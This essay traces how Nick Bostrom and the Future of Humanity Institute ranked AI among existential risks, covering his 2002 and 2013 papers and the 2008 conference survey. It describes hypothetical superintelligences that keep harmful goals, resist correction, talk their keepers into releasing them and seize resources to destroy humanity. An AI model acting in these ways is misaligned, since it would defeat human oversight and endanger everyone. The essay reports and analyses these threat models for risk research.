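# Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute on AI among existential risks

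## 2002: Bostrom's definition of existential risk and his first ranking of AI

An existential risk is a threat to humanity's entire future. Common candidates include all-out nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and anyone who wants to reduce such risks has to decide which to work on first. The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom has spent much of his career comparing them. In 2005, with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, a small research group studying large questions about the long-term future. AI safety became a major focus of the institute around 2010, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its first researchers. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

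The comparison of AI with other existential risks began before the institute existed, with Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, a paper he published while at Yale. He was by then a committed transhumanist, someone who hopes that technology will radically extend human lifespans and abilities. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Earlier writers had mostly considered one catastrophe at a time. Bostrom put them all in one scheme, and Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the unified study of existential risk from this paper.

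### What counts as existential

Bostrom classifies risks by two of their three dimensions, scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group exposed, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humanity and its successors. Intensity is how badly the harm affects each member of the group, and it is either endurable or terminal. At the personal scale, terminal harms include permanent severe brain damage and life imprisonment as well as death. Together, scope and intensity give six categories. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

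Bostrom's test for whether a disaster is existential is whether humanity could recover, not how many people die. He counts an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk because it was fairly likely and its effects might have lasted long enough to be terminal for everyone. He does not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which could be terminal for the cities targeted but would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. He also excludes a conventional world war and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, which would be horrible but endurable on a global scale because people could eventually recover.

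The third dimension is probability, by which Bostrom means subjective probability, a degree of belief given present evidence rather than a measured frequency. He illustrates this with the first atomic bomb test, which some of the scientists involved worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people who cannot tell whether an action is safe can act only on their best current estimate. Subjective probability is also the only option for most of the hazards he discusses, since humanity has never gone extinct and there are no past cases to count. A ranking based on it therefore reflects what one well-informed person believed in 2002, and new knowledge can overturn it even if nothing in the world has changed.

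Bostrom also argues that ordinary risk management fails for existential risks. Societies learn to handle fires and epidemics by trial and error, but an existential disaster would leave no chance to try again. Existing institutions and instincts developed in response to smaller dangers. Protection is also a global public good because everyone benefits whether or not they pay for it, so markets and individual countries will probably supply too little.

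### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom then sorts existential risks into four categories by outcome, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into what he calls posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. In a shriek, posthumanity is reached, but only in a narrow and poor version of what was possible. In a whimper, an advanced civilization arises and then slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value.

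Of Bostrom's four classes, only bangs require extinction. The other three depend on a view about what humanity ought to become, which critics have questioned. Beard and Torres call Bostrom's definition perhaps the most canonical one to date, but they trace it to two contestable premises, the utilitarian goal of maximizing well-being in the universe and the transhumanist hope of outgrowing human biology. For example, one of the crunches is "technological arrest", which makes a world of contented people who never manage the transition to posthumanity an existential disaster. Someone who rejects the premise can reject that category and still accept nearly everything Bostrom writes about bangs, since extinction matters on most moral views.

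### The order of the bangs

His best-known ranking lists eleven bangs in rough order of how likely he thought each was to cause the extinction of intelligent life. Nanotechnology in this list means molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical form of manufacturing with atomic precision that could include machines able to copy themselves. A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

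| Place | Hazard | Bostrom's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Self-copying machines the size of bacteria could eat or poison the biosphere, and they look easier to build than a defence |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | The climatic effects are uncertain, future arsenals could exceed those of the Cold War, and survivors might not rebuild |
| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation | If our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it could stop it |
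| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | A mistake in its goals, combined with the power to carry them out |
| 5 | Genetically engineered pathogen | A tyrant or terrorist could make a virus with long latency and high mortality |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Good engineering could prevent it, but military use may erode the safeguards |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | No list of this kind is likely to be complete |
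| 8 | Physics disasters | Particle accelerators might trigger something that present theory rules out |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Travel, the food trade and large cities help infections spread |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A body at least 1 km across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Warming might feed on itself, as perhaps happened on Venus, though technology may counter it |

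Bostrom ranks AI fourth, below nuclear war and above engineered disease. He offers the order as "a basis for further discussion", not a firm assertion, and the evidence would not support a much stronger claim. Asteroid impact, the only entry with a measured frequency, is second from the bottom. Nanotechnology weapons, which did not exist, are first, based on design studies and an argument about offence and defence. He argues that if these weapons are easier to make than defences against them, there will be a period with no defence, and small laboratories without rare materials could be enough to produce the weapons. Even with defences, two states armed with nanotechnology would have strong reasons to build up fast and to strike first.

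Bostrom cited an experiment as evidence for the danger of engineered disease. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control had accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. He cited nothing comparable for AI and did not explain why he ranked it above pathogens or below nuclear war. He thought some hazards were too improbable to list, including supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and the loss of biodiversity.

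### How a superintelligence would go wrong

The entry on AI is one short paragraph. Bostrom writes that the builders of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to wipe out humanity, if its superior intellect makes it powerful enough. For example, they might turn a subgoal, which matters only as a means to something else, into a supergoal, which the system pursues for its own sake. People want mathematical problems solved because the answers are useful or interesting to them, and they would stop wanting an answer if getting it would kill them. A machine whose supergoal is to solve the problem has no such limit. In Bostrom's example, it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked the question. Beard and Torres see Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas in this passage, and Bostrom does refer readers to a 2001 text by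 Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, for further analysis.

Bostrom's scenario does not involve an AI that hates humans. In a footnote, he dismisses the familiar film scenario of a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability as extremely improbable.

The argument depends heavily on the clause about power, which Bostrom left as an assumption in 2002. He partly defended it a year later in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper suggests that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, that copies of an artificial mind would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware, and that a superintelligence would quickly develop new technologies, including advanced weapons. Keeping it on an isolated computer with only a text link might not contain it, since it could persuade its keepers to let it out.

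Bostrom also gives a reason to expect that a superintelligence would keep a bad goal. If its top goal is X, replacing that goal with Y would make X less likely, so it would reject the change by its present standards. The same reasoning applies to a friendly goal, which is why Bostrom puts so much weight on the initial choice of goal. His example here is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. The argument depends on the machine having a definite top goal that it represents explicitly. Bostrom grants that humans often have no such goal, and he recommends that designers deliberately give a superintelligence one so that its friendliness would last.

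### AI in the other classes

Bostrom's 2002 paper ranks AI fourth among the bangs and also includes it among the shrieks. One shriek is a takeover by an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer, which improves itself until nobody can compete with it. The next is "flawed superintelligence", in which a badly programmed machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals. After that comes a repressive world regime, which could arise if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. The whole future would then reflect the peculiar values of the machine's owners or designers.

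Bostrom counts the same programming error as a bang in one place and a shriek in another. He does not explain why, but his definitions allow both. A superintelligence that killed every human would itself be an intelligence that came from Earth. Whether the outcome is the extinction of intelligent life, a bang, or a worthless kind of posthumanity, a shriek, depends on what counts as posthuman. He notices a similar difficulty in a footnote to the crunches, about a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back forever. This would be a crunch only if the superintelligence were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. Otherwise it would be a shriek.

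AI appears among the whimpers because it could speed up evolution. Human evolution is slow because a generation takes at least fifteen years or so, but uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost at once, so selection among them would be much faster. Those that spent resources on what Bostrom calls hobbies, meaning any activity that isn't maximally productive, would lose ground to those that didn't. The winning activities might not be ones we value, and the winners might not even be conscious, so the result could be a busy civilization with nothing in it worth having. Bostrom's remedy is to shape the competition deliberately, for instance by taxing those without hobbies. This works only if no rival society opts out, so it may require a single decision-maker at the highest level, which he calls a singleton. His examples are a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence.

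Bostrom ranks hazards within each class but says little about how the classes compare. He thinks a crunch is much less probable than a bang, gives the shriek scenarios "substantial probability", and calls the evolutionary whimper a weighty concern. These remarks don't establish an overall rank for AI. Flawed superintelligence is fourth among the bangs, but it could rank higher overall if its probability is split between bangs and shrieks. The paper gives no figures for calculating the total.

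### The 25 per cent

Bostrom gives only one probability, for existential disaster of any kind. He writes that setting it below 25% "would be misguided" and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He calls this his subjective opinion and gives no time frame. The figure covers crunches, shrieks and whimpers as well as extinction, so it is not an estimate of the probability of human extinction, or of extinction caused by AI. Estimates for individual hazards came only with a survey at FHI's 2008 conference.

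Bostrom describes two ways to estimate the risk of existential disaster. The direct way is to assign a probability to each route to disaster and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. The indirect way uses general facts about our situation. For example, we see no sign of alien civilizations, so there must be at least one very improbable step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads through space. If that step lies ahead of us, our prospects are poor. Bostrom thinks it may well lie behind us, in the origin of life or of complex cells, so he draws only weak conclusions from the argument. He also warns against taking comfort from our long survival, because observers will always find themselves on a planet where life survived, however rare such planets are. He suspects that people overrate dangers that make good stories, such as robot armies, and underrate those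 that don't, such as sudden extinction.

Bostrom does not show how these considerations combine into 25%, so the number is little more than his judgement. He says that even 1% would justify serious attention, given the stakes. From this he draws a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

### Why he wanted superintelligence early

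Despite these risks, Bostrom wanted superintelligence soon. He argues that bans are unreliable, because some country or company will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial value. With self-copying weapons, a single breach could end humanity. Governments and researchers have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. He therefore proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that means developing vaccines, drugs and sensors before weapons.

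Bostrom places superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argues that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point "no matter what", so delay would not avoid them. An early superintelligence could advise on policy and accelerate nanotechnology so much that less time would pass between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception is the case where uploading human minds is a better route to superintelligence than programming one. Nanotechnology would then be useful beforehand because it would make uploading much easier.

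By contrast, for nanotechnology, his top-ranked hazard, Bostrom considers monitoring, pressure on states that refuse regulation and, as a last resort, a pre-emptive attack on them.

Bostrom's 2003 paper argues for speed more briefly. If humanity develops nanotechnology first, it must survive both that and superintelligence, whereas developing superintelligence first may let it avoid the danger from nanotechnology and many others. He concludes that the way to minimize overall risk is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

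The argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology depends partly on how much haste would raise the risk. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it comes first, *m* the smaller chance if a friendly superintelligence already exists to help, and *s* the chance that superintelligence goes wrong. Humanity survives both with probability (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*) if nanotechnology comes first, and (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) if superintelligence does. The second is higher whenever *m* is smaller than *n*. But this assumes *s* is the same in both cases, and a rushed project may be more dangerous than a patient one. Suppose *n* is 10%, *m* is 1% and *s* is 20% for a patient project (illustrative figures, none of them Bostrom's). Developing nanotechnology first then gives a 72% chance of survival, and developing superintelligence first is better only if *s* stays below about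 27% despite the rush. Bostrom asks for great care, but he does not estimate in either paper how much time care would take or how far haste would raise the risk.

Later writers have questioned both halves of the policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about accelerating defensive technologies, an idea close to Bostrom's, because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain, though they might still avert some risks. The preference for early superintelligence also looks weaker if AI is the greatest of the dangers, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) holds. That paper separates the one-off risk of a transition, such as the invention of a new technology, from the risk that builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Since AI is probably the largest one-off risk, an extra year before superintelligence might reduce the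 total risk even if nobody can slow the other technologies. The same reasoning does not support a delay of centuries, because humanity would then have to survive the other dangerous inventions without a superintelligence to help.

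## 2008: the Global Catastrophic Risks volume and the Oxford conference survey

Six years after his first ranking, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, published *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a volume of chapters they had commissioned from specialists on asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, AI and other hazards. It came out on 3 July, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book. Two weeks later, the institute held a conference in Oxford on the same subject and asked participants for numerical estimates of the risks.

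*Global Catastrophic Risks* covers more than existential risk. The editors use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, is too small. One that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars counts, even if some region of the world escapes. The editors leave the range in between vague. By this standard global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Black Death, the Spanish flu and the two world wars, and humanity recovered from each of these. Existential risks are the especially severe subset from which humanity could not recover.

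### Where the editors put AI

The book sorts its hazards into risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences and risks from hostile acts. The second group includes AI, climate change, pandemics, particle accelerator accidents and social collapse. The third includes nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism. The editors say the division is "for convenience only" and often fairly arbitrary. They count pandemics as unintended consequences, for example, because germs could spread worldwide only after travel had connected the continents. Placing AI among the unintended consequences fits Bostrom's 2002 scenario, in which its builders make a mistake. No chapter is devoted to the deliberate misuse of AI.

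The editors do not rank the hazards in their introduction, and they warn readers not to treat the number of pages on a risk as a measure of its seriousness. They do loosely order the hazards by time. Pandemic disease is already a major risk. Nuclear war, the misuse of biotechnology, social or economic collapse and perhaps nuclear terrorism are substantial risks now or will be within about a decade. Molecular manufacturing, AI and totalitarianism "may rise in prominence" over a somewhat longer period, and all three could be existential.

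So the editors rank AI among the less urgent risks, but they think that in the long run machines more intelligent than humans could be among the greatest challenges humanity faces, and arguably the greatest. They add that there is less agreement that AI is a serious concern than that pandemics are, and that a friendly superintelligence could remove many of the other risks.

They also don't think the largest risk should always get the most money. Some dangers may be impossible to reduce, while a smaller one may be worth tackling first if the solution is cheap, as with the thinning of the ozone layer. They note that ageing causes perhaps two-thirds of the 57 million deaths each year, and would top any list of catastrophic risks if it were only probable rather than certain. Judged by expected deaths alone, partial progress against ageing might save more lives than eliminating some of the hazards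 in the book.

### Yudkowsky's case for worrying about AI

In his chapter on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further than the editors, calling the challenge of smarter-than-human intelligence "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". He also presents it as humanity's way out of its other dangers. He has no accident statistics or confirmed model to work from, and he thinks this makes AI more worrying than hazards that have them.

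Much of the chapter is about how people misjudge machines. Yudkowsky argues that humans evolved to predict other humans and try to predict anything they call intelligent in the same way. He cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil, who gave people stories about a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. The participants still described the computer in strongly human terms when they answered questions about the stories or retold them. Yudkowsky argues that human motives are a poor guide to what an AI would do, because human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

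Yudkowsky therefore describes a powerful AI as an optimization process, a system that can steer the world towards a narrow target. A good chess player does this on a small scale. A weaker opponent can't predict the player's moves but can predict that the player will win. What happens to us depends on the AI's target, and Yudkowsky warns against inferring what an AI *would* do from what it *could* do. He applies this to pessimists too, since an AI able to wipe out humanity wouldn't necessarily choose to.

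Yudkowsky argues that AI is dangerous because a safe goal is hard to specify, and he describes two ways to fail. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong goal. Someone might program an AI to bring about communism, believing it would make people happy, and the AI would then pursue communism whether or not it made them happy. In a technical failure, the builders choose a good goal but the code does something else. Yudkowsky imagines an AI trained to value smiling human faces. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing what people want. Once it is powerful, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles, because they satisfy the same test. Testing the AI while it was weak would not reveal the fault, and by the time the fault appeared, the AI might be able to resist correction.

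This would be manageable if AI improved slowly enough for people to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks it may not, because an AI good at designing AI could improve itself, and the improved version could do so again. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added material slowly, and every reaction died out while *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers, was below 1. At *k* = 1.0006, with about ten generations a second, the reaction doubled every two minutes, since 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is about 2.

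For AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. At 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,670 in total, or 1/(1 − 0.9994), and then the process stops. At 1.0006, the total keeps growing. A small difference in an AI's ability could therefore make a large difference to the outcome. The analogy shows how a sudden jump could follow from steady progress, but not that *k* would exceed 1 for AI or how long each round of improvement would take. Physicists could measure *k* as they built the reactor, but Yudkowsky had no such measurement for AI, and *k* might fall as the easy improvements ran out.

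His argument also requires that the AI be able to act on the world. Electronic circuits could in principle run a mind a million times faster than a brain, so that it did a year's thinking every 31 seconds. In one of his scenarios, such a mind works out how proteins fold, orders custom DNA from online laboratories, and persuades or pays someone to mix the products. The resulting proteins build better machinery, which eventually leads to molecular nanotechnology. The AI does not have to hate anyone to do harm, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

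If all this is right, the first AI to pass some threshold could decide the outcome for everyone. Yudkowsky concludes that this AI has to be safe, and that researchers must work out how to make it safe beforehand. If progress turns out to be gradual, he thinks it might be enough for most AIs to be safe, since they could protect people from the rest.

The argument depends most on the step about speed. Yudkowsky considers sharp jumps likely but says he can't calculate their probability. He also defends assuming them as a precaution, since a design that survives a sudden jump should also survive slow growth. That is a good reason for engineers to prepare for the worst case, but it doesn't make the worst case more probable, so it gives little help in ranking the risk from AI against the risk from nuclear war.

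### The climate chapter's different standard

David Frame and Myles Allen had much better evidence for their chapter on climate change. They can write a simple version of the problem in one line:

*C* × (rate of warming) = *F* − *λT*

Here *T* is the rise in temperature, *F* is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, *C* is the heat capacity of the system (mostly the oceans), and *λ* measures how strongly the planet sheds heat as it warms. Warming stops when *T* = *F*/*λ*. With plausible values, both this equation and the much larger climate models of the time gave a fairly smooth rise of about 1.5 to 5.8°C during the twenty-first century.

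A catastrophe would require something to break this pattern. Melting permafrost might release methane and increase *F*, for example, or *λ* might change as the planet warmed. Frame and Allen take these possibilities seriously but find their probabilities "exceptionally hard to quantify". Experts' estimates of the chance that the Atlantic's overturning circulation would collapse after 4°C of warming ranged from about 0 to 60%. Frame and Allen conclude that 4°C would probably be dangerous but not necessarily a terminal threat, and that the challenges for our descendants look "tough, but endurable".

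In his review of the volume, Seth Baum of Pennsylvania State University takes the chapter to mean that climate change is unlikely to be a global catastrophic risk any time soon. The editors agree about the next several decades but say the concern is later effects. Humanity could endure a harm that meets the book's threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses, so Frame and Allen's conclusion applies more to extinction than to that threshold.

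The two chapters also treat ignorance differently. Frame and Allen have a tested model and hesitate to base policy on surprises outside it. Yudkowsky has no such model and regards its absence as a reason for more concern. This difference in attitude to unknown probabilities may help persuade readers who compare the chapters that AI is the greater danger.

### What the conference participants thought

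At the conference of 17–20 July, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. They asked the same kind of question about each hazard, which the book had not done. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the survey as informal. The table gives the median, or middle, answer to each question. Its last column was calculated by division and was not part of the survey.

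| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction median ÷ billion-dead median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
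| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% | – |

AI ties with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, but it ranks seventh of eight for the chance of killing at least a million people, ahead of only nanotechnology accidents. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are both rated three times as likely as AI to kill at least a million people, and twice as likely to kill at least a billion. Someone concerned mainly with deaths this century would therefore rank these hazards quite differently from someone concerned mainly with extinction. Nuclear war is well below AI in the survey's extinction ranking, although it was above AI in Bostrom's 2002 order, which was also about extinction.

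The last column suggests why AI moves up so far. For AI, the extinction median equals the billion-dead median, so respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster on that scale would probably kill everyone. For nuclear war, the extinction median is only a tenth of the billion-dead median. *Global Catastrophic Risks* had made a similar distinction: with superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagines it, we may be "completely safe or altogether doomed", whereas wars and plagues vary in size. The book cites studies in which an all-out war between the United States and Russia kills roughly 130 to 290 million people in the two countries, before any famine or nuclear winter. Even a war that bad would leave most of humanity alive unless the indirect effects were enormous.

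The median estimate for a billion deaths from AI is half the median for a million deaths, though, which leaves room for smaller disasters. The ratios also don't show what any one person believed. Suppose three people put the chance of a billion deaths from AI at 2%, 5% and 40%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 5% and 10%. Both medians are 5%, yet two of the three think humanity might survive a disaster that kills a billion people.

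The table also allows a rough check on the overall figure of 19%. If the hazards are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each. Nuclear war is already part of "all wars", so it drops out. The calculation is then

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 15.6%.

Hazards missing from the list would have to add an independent risk of about 4% to bring the total to 19%. That seems plausible, because respondents named several others, including climate disasters, a totalitarian world government and threats nobody can specify. But the match may be partly luck, because medians don't strictly combine this way and the categories overlap further. Armies could use nanotechnology weapons in a war, for example, and if all of the war risk came from those weapons, the combined figure would be only about 12%.

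Nor is the 19% comparable with Bostrom's broader, open-ended 2002 figure of at least 25%, since the survey asked only about extinction before 2100.

Respondents also disagreed about what to do about the new technologies. Some wanted governments to avoid funding AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people developed them and understood the risks. They agreed more about biotechnology, where many wanted better defences against misuse.

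### How far to trust the numbers

Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat their results with caution. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes and then chosen to answer the survey, so they were probably more worried than most experts. The survey report does not give their number or their fields. Without the number, readers cannot tell whether the difference between 5% for AI and 4% for war comes from just one or two people's answers.

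Sandberg and Bostrom also left blank answers out of the medians, although they acknowledge that some blanks may have meant zero. This could matter a lot for a hazard that many people consider impossible. For example, if 30 people gave a figure for AI and another 10 left the question blank to mean zero, counting those 10 as zeros would move the median from the middle of the 30 answers to about a third of the way up from the bottom.

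The choice of questions may also have affected the order. The survey had no question on climate change, so its results can't show where climate change would have ranked. For AI, participants estimated the total killed, but for pandemics they estimated only the number killed in the single biggest one. Several moderate pandemics could therefore kill more than a million people in total without meeting the survey's million-death threshold.

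Sandberg and Bostrom name two biases. Unpacking bias leads people to give a danger more weight when it is listed separately than when it is part of a general category, so the hazards named in the survey would get more weight. With the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and people at a conference on catastrophes have plenty of examples in mind.

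Later researchers have criticised estimates of extinction risk more generally. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) argue that no existing estimate rests on a rigorous method suited to existential risks. They compare simply asking people for a number (elicitation) with more structured techniques, such as Bayesian networks, which break a forecast into linked probabilities. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, review the methods behind 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and find no uniquely best one. They judge the methods by rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. The conference questionnaire is clearly accessible and easy to communicate, but weak on rigour, because respondents didn't have to show how they reached their numbers.

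There is still a case for asking experts for estimates, because the worst catastrophes have no past cases to count. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's reply to that review, makes this point. Bostrom and Ćirković argue that studying only the risks with good data would leave out many of the largest. Baum faults their book for having no chapter on expert elicitation or on the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers.

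Refusing to estimate a disaster's probability doesn't avoid the problem, and an explicit guess can at least be criticized. The judge Richard Posner shows in his chapter of the volume that spending on prevention already implies a rough probability. If a government spends 1 million dollars a year to prevent a disaster that would cost 1 billion, it is acting as though the annual chance were around 1 in 1,000.

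For these reasons the survey is more useful for identifying large differences in risk than small ones. The median estimate for extinction by AI is more than 150 times that for nuclear terrorism, and a gap that large could remain even if the responses were considerably biased. The ranking of AI, nanotechnology weapons and war could easily change with different respondents.

Other estimates from the period offer only a partial check on the survey. In the World Economic Forum's 2007 risk report, which Bostrom and Ćirković discuss, business leaders, economists and academics considered risks over the next ten years. Their top three by number of deaths were pandemics, disease in the developing world, and interstate and civil war. War and natural pandemics also come first in the survey's million-dead column, but the report's ranking does not cover extinction.

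The political scientist Graham Allison offered to bet, at odds of 51 to 49, that terrorists would carry out a nuclear attack within ten years unless governments took radical new steps against proliferation. No such attack followed. One miss at nearly even odds proves little about Allison's judgement, but forecasts like his can be checked within a decade, unlike forecasts of human extinction.

The British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change assumed in 2006 that humanity had a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. That comes to about 9.5% over a century, half the conference's median estimate of the overall risk. The review used the figure to decide how much weight to give future costs and benefits, and did not derive it from a study of extinction.

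## 2013: the case for putting existential risk first, and what it says about AI

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom's fullest case for reducing existential risk, cites both the conference's 19% and the Stern Review's 9.5%. Bostrom writes that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century are "fairly typical" among people who have examined the issue, but that the most reasonable estimate might be much higher or lower. The two figures support that range only loosely, because they cover extinction alone and his total also includes disasters that people survive.

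Bostrom's earlier estimates were higher. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he repeated his 2002 minimum of 25% and specified that it applied to this century. He also reported the philosopher John Leslie's 30% chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees's view that our odds of surviving this century are no better than even. But he warned that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them, which may bias published estimates upwards.

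In the 2013 paper, Bostrom argues that natural hazards are unlikely to wipe out humanity within a century, since we have survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He attributes most of the risk to human activity and names advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as significant sources, without ranking them. He comes closer to a ranking in a companion piece for general readers, *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013). There he writes that there "appear to be" significant risks in those three technologies, and that there "might also be" significant risk in nuclear arms races, climate change and several other things. He does not explain why nuclear war, second on his 2002 list, is now in the less certain group.

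### Where AI falls in the new classes

Bostrom also replaced his bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four classes based on technological maturity, meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible.

| Class | What happens | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An AI destroys humanity and leaves no intelligent successor |
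| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | The world permanently loses the ability to develop advanced technology, including AI |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential and that nobody can put right | Unconscious machines replace people, or competition among machines wears away what we value |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Superintelligent advice makes this less likely |

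The AI examples for extinction and stagnation follow from the definitions, while the other two are Bostrom's own. As in the "whimper" he described in 2002, unconscious machines could build a wealthy and capable future with no conscious beings in it. A survey with questions only about deaths or economic output could miss this problem.

A superintelligence that kills everyone is as hard to classify as it was in 2002, because it could count as intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom now adds that a machine civilization able to invent the remaining technologies quickly would already be mature. So if the superintelligence outlived humanity, the result would probably be a flawed realization rather than "human extinction", even though every human was dead. The conference's 5% estimate for extinction by AI therefore isn't directly an estimate for the "human extinction" class.

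### The argument for priority

Bostrom's argument starts from a simplified moral theory in which lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. On these assumptions, the main loss in an existential catastrophe is the future that never happens.

He illustrates this with a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

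To estimate what would be lost, Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for that billion years. With lives of about a century,

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so reducing existential risk by that much is worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. (The FAQ gives ten billion, which is a slip.) This is his most conservative estimate. If future minds run on computers and spread through space, he puts the potential at 10⁵² lives or more, and even a 1% chance that this is right would swamp the earthbound figure.

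Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind. His maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He recommends it as a guide to priorities, not an absolute principle, because there are other moral ends.

Following maxipok means making existential catastrophe less likely. This differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because we can never completely rule out extinction, the worst case always includes it. Under maximin, we would therefore do whatever is best on the assumption that we are doomed, which Bostrom says means partying as if there were no tomorrow.

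### When a study finds a tiny risk

With stakes this large, very small probabilities matter, and Bostrom warns that published estimates of them can be misleading. He takes the point from three colleagues at the institute. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain, a study that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

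P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the study's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the study's own estimate, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the study is wrong.

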